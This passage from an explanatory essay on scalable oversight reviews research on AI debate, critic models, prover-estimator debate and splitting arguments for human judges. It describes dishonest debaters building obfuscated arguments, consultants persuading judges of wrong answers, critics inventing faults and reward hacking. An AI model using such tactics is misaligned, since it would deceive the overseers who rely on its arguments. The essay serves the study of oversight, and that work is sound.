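After the discussion, debate's advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the result for sceptics could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Much of the overall gap comes from the harm consultants did. In the 140 sessions where the consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and puts debate's advantage at 4 to 10%.

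Showing people arguments for both answers seems mainly to protect them from a persuasive argument for the wrong one, and the results of Recchia and colleagues' two-argument condition also suggested this. The gain over people's own first judgments was smaller, at 7 points.

### When the judge can see everything

An overseer reading a proof can see the whole proof but lacks the skill to judge it, so experiments that hide a story from the judge are a poor guide. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations using models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. When only the debaters could see an article, debate also beat the judge working alone. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge and debaters saw the same material, debate was at most slightly better than the judge alone.

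Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. The judge found the adviser equally convincing whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer. When an opponent argued back, the judge was much better at spotting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

Researchers at New York University tried to test debate with a real gap in skill between human judges and AI debaters. They asked five people who could not program which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with GPT-4-Turbo and later Claude 3 Opus as debaters or consultants. The judges could also use a search engine but seldom did. After two pilots of ten debates and ten consultancies each, the researchers dropped the project in its existing form. On easy questions the models could not argue competently for a wrong output, and on harder ones even the model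 defending the right output made too many mistakes. Because the models argued poorly for wrong outputs, judges did well with consultancy too, and the pilots never created the danger that debate is supposed to guard against, a consultant who persuades the judge of a wrong answer. The failure is little evidence about debate itself, and the much stronger models of 2026 might make the experiment workable.

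### A single critic and its invented faults

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI studied a simpler arrangement. They trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were harder to criticise.

In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues trained an AI model to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the model also reported nonexistent bugs, which could lead a reader to reject sound code. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their main contribution was to filter out false alarms.

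### A critic for a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked when a critic helps a judge who can already see the problem and the answer. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer. Another copy of the same model, the critic, read it, said whether it agreed and gave reasons. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison setup, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. In both setups, no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

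The tasks were 976 programming problems, for which hidden tests marked the solutions right or wrong, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few grids that change according to an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages an F1 score for right answers and one for wrong answers, so both classes count equally. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects with the share of the judge's rejections that are correct. The score for right answers combines the same two shares for acceptances. The unaided overseer from the first example, who rejected 6 of 10 wrong solutions and 9 of 90 right ones, would score 0.70. Someone who accepted everything would score 0.47, despite higher raw accuracy.

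Debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three pairs of models and made no detectable difference for the other two. The published shares of each kind of error imply roughly these rates:

| Proposer and critic / judge | Wrong answers rejected, consultancy → debate | Right answers rejected, consultancy → debate | Wrong answers rejected by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | 39% → 67% | 5% → 5% | 73% |
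| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 51% → 78% | 1% → 0% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, logic | 30% → 53% | 4% → 1% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | 58% → 58% | 7% → 5% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 62% → 57% | 16% → 12% | 63% |

For the first three pairs, the judge caught many more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, so it had not simply become stricter.

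Consultancy is again a weak baseline, because the proposer's defence can mislead the judge. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it rejected about 60% of the wrong answers and 35% of the right ones. When it also saw the critic's opening comment, it rejected about 51% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones. The comment made the judge much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mostly by reassuring it about the right ones, but slightly more wrong answers got through. An overseer who mainly fears missing errors might not want that change.

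In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers added three pairs on mathematics. Debate beat consultancy for two of them. But in all three, the judge did worse with the proposer's defence than with the answer alone. The judge did better with the critic's opening comment than with the answer alone for only one pair, the larger Qwen models, where macro-F1 was 0.64 with the answer alone, 0.54 with the defence and 0.71 with the critique.

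### Checking a critique or trusting it

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps when it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats what it says as a claim to verify rather than as testimony to summarise.

One of the programming problems shows what verification involves. The program has to build a tree, a branching structure of n connected points, whose subtree sizes add up to s. A point's subtree size is the number of points in its branch, including itself. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other points connect directly to the top one. With three points, the total is at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The proposed program rejected s as too small only if it was less than n, so it would accept the impossible request n = 3, s = 3.

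Without a critic, the judge reran the examples supplied with the problem, tried one trivial case and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued from the smallest possible total. The judge worked out that bound again, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program. But the published transcript shows that the critic had erred in its opening comment, where it tested n = 2 and s = 2, which is also impossible, and recorded the program's "Yes" as correct.

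In another problem, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic identified this input but wrongly predicted that the program would print 0. The gpt-oss judge responded with a table in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. No such rule existed, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' reasoning to see how common each behaviour was. Among correct verdicts, the three judges that benefited from debate did some checking of their own in at least 91% of cases when a critic was present. But a critic can also make a judge less careful. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and in 16% of cases when it saw just the critic's opening comment.

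This is suggestive evidence for the second condition, but it can't separate the two conditions. Both failed in the same two pairs, and the judges that checked more were also more capable. No person confirmed the reviewer's labels. The judges that benefited also rejected wrong answers about as often as their critics did, as they would have if they had copied the critic.

In the update, Elasky and colleagues lean towards that explanation and suspect that the judges are mostly "rubber stamping", though this may overstate the copying. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. A judge that only copied the critic would score 1 and 0. The gap was also nearly as large for gpt-oss, which gained nothing from debate on these problems, so the gap doesn't explain why some judges benefited.

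Telling a judge to be sceptical did not reliably help. The original instructions told it to distrust the proposer's defence and to find an input on which the program failed before rejecting it. The larger Qwen pair's judge sometimes made up a failure. It rejected a correct program that both debaters had endorsed, citing a bug that the preceding line of code made impossible. Simpler instructions raised this judge's macro-F1 by 8 points in consultancy but barely changed it in debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse.

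With a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, debate's advantage also fell from 14 points to 3. To find out whether a critic would help its overseers, an organisation could follow the researchers' advice and first test both on a small set of answers known to be right or wrong. If the critic does no better than the overseers do alone, its comments will probably not help them.

### Whether replies add anything

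For the three pairs that benefited, verdicts after the critic's opening comment matched verdicts after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pair, stopping at the opening comment cost about a third as much as running the full debate. A second independent consultant, also giving one-sided advice, was no substitute for a critic. On the programming problems, adding one did not significantly help the larger Qwen pair's judge and made the smaller pair's judge worse.

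Replies may matter more when the judge is very weak. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a model trained on a judge's verdicts about its debates. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to fewer than fifty words, its verdicts held up best if it read the first debater, the opponent and then the first debater's reply. They held up less well without the reply, and worst with only the first debater's opening turn. An ordinary judge gained nothing from the reply. A non-expert checking a research proof may be more like the weakened judge.

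A commenter on the June update objected that a critic who is free to agree is only part of a more elaborate grading system, and that scalable oversight has to work against an opponent who is trying to win. The objection is fair, because these critics had no reason to mislead the judge. A critic rewarded for persuading judges could learn to invent convincing faults.

### Tests that record where the error is

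A critic that calls a solution wrong hasn't necessarily found the actual error. In a mathematics pilot by Elasky and colleagues, a critic endorsed a solution with the right final answer after accepting, without scrutiny, the step it depended on. Grading by final answer would count that critic as correct.

The answer key can be wrong too. In an earlier experiment on a popular set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% after seeing the answer alone. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and unclear instructions. One task asked for a series covering every day from a start date to an end date, including both, but its test rejected programs that included both. An automated check of all 1,140 tasks flagged 57% of them.

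FindTheFlaws, which Gabriel Recchia and colleagues released in 2025, lets researchers check whether a critic, or a person reading a critique, has found the right fault. It contains five sets of questions with long solutions, in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts either confirmed each solution or marked the specific errors in it. Researchers could show the same solutions to three groups of people, one with no critique, one with a critique of the marked error, and one with a critique that objects to a sound step. Comparing the last two groups would show whether people check critiques or defer to them. This remains the main gap in the evidence, because the 2026 study had no human participants.

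### What a critique should contain

Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for objections that a judge can test, such as the smallest input on which a program fails, rather than for disagreement in general. Applied to the false proof that 12 divides n whenever it divides n², such a critique might read:

> Step 3 says, "4 divides n. Proof: by step 1 and the prime rule, since 4 is prime." This is wrong because the prime rule covers only primes, and 4 = 2 × 2. For example, if n = 6, then 4 divides n², which is 36, but 4 does not divide 6.

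"The divisibility argument lacks rigour" would also be a correct criticism, but it would send the reader back to search the whole proof.

When a critic objects to a step, software should copy that step into the objection, because critics misquote. On one logic puzzle, the critic worked out the right rule but objected to the proposer's correct grid because it misread a 6 as a 7. It repeated the objection even after the proposer quoted the row again. An interface that pasted in the row would have exposed the mistake immediately.

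When a critique names the exact fault, a reader can reject it if it is wrong as well as accept it if it is right. This matters most for code, where it is easy to make a false objection sound plausible. The critics in the 2026 study rejected about 4% to 16% of the correct programs, but only 1% to 3% of the correct grids. One critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that updates a counter, and reported an output of −1 when the program prints 3.

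Running the program would have settled both that dispute and the one about an input of 0 in seconds. A critic should therefore supply the input and the expected output, and a computer should run the test where possible. The reader still has to confirm that the expected output is right. Passing the test refutes only this objection, since the program may fail on other inputs. For a claim about the world, the equivalent is a document or measurement that the overseer can look up, such as the wiring diagram for the pumps. Some arguments are too long for a single objection of this kind to settle.

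A critic that finds no errors should list the cases it tried, so that the overseer can see what its approval covers. In the tree problem, the list would have included n = 2 and s = 2 with the answer "Yes". A reader who tried to draw that tree would have found that two points always give a total of 3, not 2.

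## Splitting long arguments into parts a person can judge

One objection can settle a dispute over a short program, but some arguments run to thousands of steps, any of which could be wrong. An overseer may still be able to judge such an argument if two AI systems break it into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one a person can check.

### From a long argument to one claim

The argument then forms a tree, like Lamport's multi-level proofs, and its leaves are small enough for a person to judge. In Lamport's format the reader chooses which steps to expand, but here an AI critic chooses, and the overseer judges only the leaf those choices lead to.

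If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, an overseer who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it, and would have to check 950 to have a 95% chance. A critic that can locate the error can narrow the search by identifying which half of the argument contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten halvings, the overseer has only one step to judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large change to a program. The reviewing system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The system that wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to a step that calls a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by looking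 up which version the live system runs, without reading the rest of the code.

### Errors that nobody can locate

The ten halvings work only if the critic knows where the error is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, though neither can find the error. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their first example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has published. The honest debater says the number isn't prime, runs a test that can show this without finding the factors, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without knowing more about the factors. If the dishonest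 debater keeps dividing the range, the honest one has to guess each time.

The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest proof contains an error somewhere. The overseer then sees two long arguments, each opposed by a debater who can't point to a specific error. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than following the proof. They think similar tricks are harder to expose in ordinary subjects.

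They also show how to build such an argument in pure logic. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that nobody can settle and that has an even chance of being true, such as "the digit of π in position 10³⁰ is even". Then assert two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which. The debater can split each of them again in a similar way, giving four claims with one false, then eight, and 1,024 after ten rounds. The result is like the 1,000-step argument, except that the critic can now do no better than choose at random. In a real debate, A would be a statement relevant to the question that an honest debater might also make.

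### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano ran into the problem while testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. The questions were physics problems, for example about icebergs or a ball on a string. To get judges who were careful but not experts, they chose people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. At the leaves of the tree, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was almost 100% or 96% likely, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

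These results are worked examples rather than a measured success rate. According to a reply under the post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Barnes has since suggested that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust a long argument only if random checks would expose a flaw in it. Random checks can do this if the argument is short or if it fails only when many steps are wrong. Suppose the 1,000-step argument holds unless at least 100 steps are wrong. If it fails, checking 50 random steps will find an error more than 99% of the time. But they believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument, partly because much of what experts know comes from experience and they can't explain it to a layperson.

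### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve the problem by no longer requiring the critic to find the error. In their method, a system called the prover argues for an answer to a yes-or-no question, and a second system, the estimator, only assigns each claim a probability of being true.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the closer they agree.
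2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Those figures imply a new probability for the claim above. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses the difference. The estimator's score is always the reverse of the prover's.
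5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the two repeat from step 2 for higher stakes.
6. At the last level, a person judges the claim, and the prover's reward depends on how far the estimator's probability was from that verdict.

Suppose a claim is true but the estimator gives it a probability of only 30%, and the honest prover challenges this as too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims then imply 80%, the estimator loses 0.5 times the stake to the prover. To avoid that loss, the estimator must also misjudge a subclaim, which the prover can then challenge in the same way until the estimator contradicts itself or a person judges a leaf.

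Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into four subclaims, one of them false, and neither system can tell which. In an ordinary debate, a critic would have to guess and would be wrong three times in four. The estimator can give each subclaim 75% and still give the main claim 0%, because one of the four is certain to be false. If the prover challenges one of the 75% estimates as too low, it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 the rest of the time, which averages to zero. The prover can count on a reward only for agreeing with the estimator at the start, so it does best by giving the right answer.

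The researchers prove versions of completeness and soundness. An honest prover wins if its argument is stable (a condition explained below) and it can answer all the subclaims it raises. A dishonest prover gains little on average, even with an unstable argument, if the estimator uses somewhat more computing power than the prover.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for building one is impractical because it requires knowing the right answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds one. The prover can use only a few subclaims at each level. Going from 2 to 10 subclaims multiplies the proof's bound on the estimator's size by about 84 million. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so they don't ensure that any particular verdict is right, and the paper reports no experiments.

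### Which arguments are stable

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about its conclusion. The researchers measure stability with a number, ρ, which is lower for more stable arguments. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that errors change the conclusion is at most ρ × ε. The drug example in the table is adapted from theirs.

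| Argument | Fewest errors that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of evidence, each enough alone | All 3 | 1 |
| A drug works if most studies favour it, and 8 of 12 do | 2 of the 8 | 4 |
| A 12-step proof that needs every step | Any 1 of the 12 | 12 |

To see why ρ is 4 for the drug, suppose that two of the eight favourable studies, chosen at random, turn out to be wrong. Each of the eight then has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, but the favourable majority is certain to disappear. ρ would still be 4 with 12,000 studies in the same proportions, whereas it would be 12,000 for a 12,000-step proof.

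Reviews of scientific evidence and cases built on many witnesses or documents can therefore be stable. Mathematical proofs usually aren't, and neither are most safety arguments in which every condition must hold. Repeatedly splitting a proof in half doesn't help. Each level of a 1,000-step proof would have a ρ of only 2, but the product over ten levels is about 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed to produce a useful training signal grows in proportion to that product, so the protocol would be hardly better than searching the steps at random.

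Their own paper shows how fragile proofs can be. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and corrected it in the version dated July 2026.

Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that introduced the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's view of the problem much. The original difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones that look the same, and an overseer could always be safe by rejecting both. This objection seems right for unstable arguments, where the protocol gains soundness but raises false alarms. The paper suggests that future systems might prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use debate for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence.

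### Splitting programs for people to repair

The way a task is split can make a large difference to the people who correct the work. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 30 programmers to correct faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. Eleven of the programmers were experts, including six olympiad medallists, and the other 19 were less skilled. The work took 177 hours in total.

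The researchers had a model divide each program into smaller functions, each with a description of its task. To choose good divisions, they measured how quickly and how fully people could repair programs divided in different ways, and asked those people what had helped. The model then used a few of these cases as examples.

| | Original program | Divided program |
|---|---|---|
| Fully repaired by non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
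| Fully repaired by experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Non-experts' time to reach a 68% pass rate on tests | 40 min | 12 min |

With divided programs, non-experts did about as well as experts did without them. The benefit was large on hard problems and minimal on easy ones. In one problem, the divided program had a function that toggled a single door and another that called it for each door. This division made it obvious that the program treated the doors as independent, although in the problem they affected one another.

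Every program was faulty, so the experiment measured how well people repair errors, not whether they can tell good programs from bad ones. Wen and colleagues also did not test subtle errors of the kind that mislead readers. When people compared two divisions without trying to repair the programs, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, given the examples, picked it 78.1% of the time.

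### Splits that lose the question

Two later studies had people judge answers rather than repair programs, and the results were much weaker. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average. The model answered the subtasks it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the model combined the answers.

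People's accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that needed web search, but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure rests on 30 questions or fewer, so the exact sizes mean little. The more informative result is that splitting did not help at all with deciding whether an AI system was behaving deceptively. Xu and colleagues found that the model had divided up the subject of the conversation rather than the question of deception. For a conversation about gardening, it produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the system was being deceptive.

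*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method with Gemini, using 416 raters and 3,957 questions. Overall, raters were 62.5% accurate without help and 64.5% accurate when the questions were split. But on the questions that Gemini itself got wrong, splitting them was associated with a fall in accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters recognised 84.9% of the detailed unsafe plans they saw with the questions split, compared with 89.7% without help.

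This is probably because people had little left to judge. On one set of questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work. The researchers caution that their comparison doesn't establish cause, but the pattern resembles the deference seen in other experiments. When subtasks come with answers already filled in, raters can miss an error as easily as they can when reading a fluent explanation.

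Some parts may also be no easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about another, a question on which experts may disagree. It argues that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the original question, but warns that combining the judgements is difficult when doubts about the parts are connected.

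### When people misjudge the leaves

Even when an argument is split perfectly, the result depends on how accurately a person judges the parts. Suppose an argument has 20 sound parts and an overseer wrongly rejects 5% of sound parts. If the mistakes are independent, the overseer will reject at least one part, and therefore the whole argument, 64% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore states its guarantees in terms of how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

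Asking several people can reduce random mistakes, but not mistakes that they all tend to make. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a debate rule to handle these shared mistakes. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which, and lets the critic replace the human answers to any questions up to that fraction. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, the defender would win only with an argument that still holds under every such set of replacements. Irving is less sure what would happen with real systems.

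The rule also depends on which questions the fraction covers. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could steer every debate towards that 1%. Counting only the questions that debates reach would avoid this problem, but people's error rate on those questions would still be an assumption.

Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known right answers. Irving replied that for some questions, teams with more time and expertise can give better answers, which would reveal some of the errors. He also suggested that developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly, though he admitted that this "isn't amazing".

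Neither reply fully answers the objection. More expertise exposes only the mistakes that experts don't share, and developers can raise ε as far as is practical without knowing whether that gives enough protection. In another comment, Irving says that people working on AI safety like to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which is a mistake that experts may well share.

Dai also suggested that the rule might make it too easy for the critic to win. Questions about one power plant, for instance, are a tiny fraction of all questions, so the critic could replace every answer about that plant and defeat any argument that the plant is safe. Irving's reply did not address this.

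### What makes an argument suitable for splitting

The parts need to be independent, so that a person can judge each one alone and one mistake doesn't invalidate several. Suppose three lines of evidence each support a conclusion, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 8,000. If all three rely on the same faulty sensor, that chance could be as high as 1 in 20.

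Each part also has to include what it depends on. If the claim about each cooling pump includes its power supply, an overseer who judges the claims separately can still see that the pumps share one. The overseer also needs to judge whether the parts together answer the original question. Barnes and Christiano added this as a separate question in their debates, because a dishonest debater could make only true claims and still imply something false. An overseer who asked the same question would have noticed that the split that covered gardening left out deception.

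Finally, the conclusion has to hold even if the argument contains a few errors. The pump argument's conclusion doesn't, but its author could claim only that cooling failures are rare, and support that with the wiring diagram, tests of each pump and the operating records of similar plants. If those sources are independent and each is strong enough alone, the conclusion still holds when one of them contains an error.

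Many proofs and programs can't be made robust in this way because they depend on every part. An overseer can still split them, but then either someone has to know where an error would be, or a program has to check every leaf.
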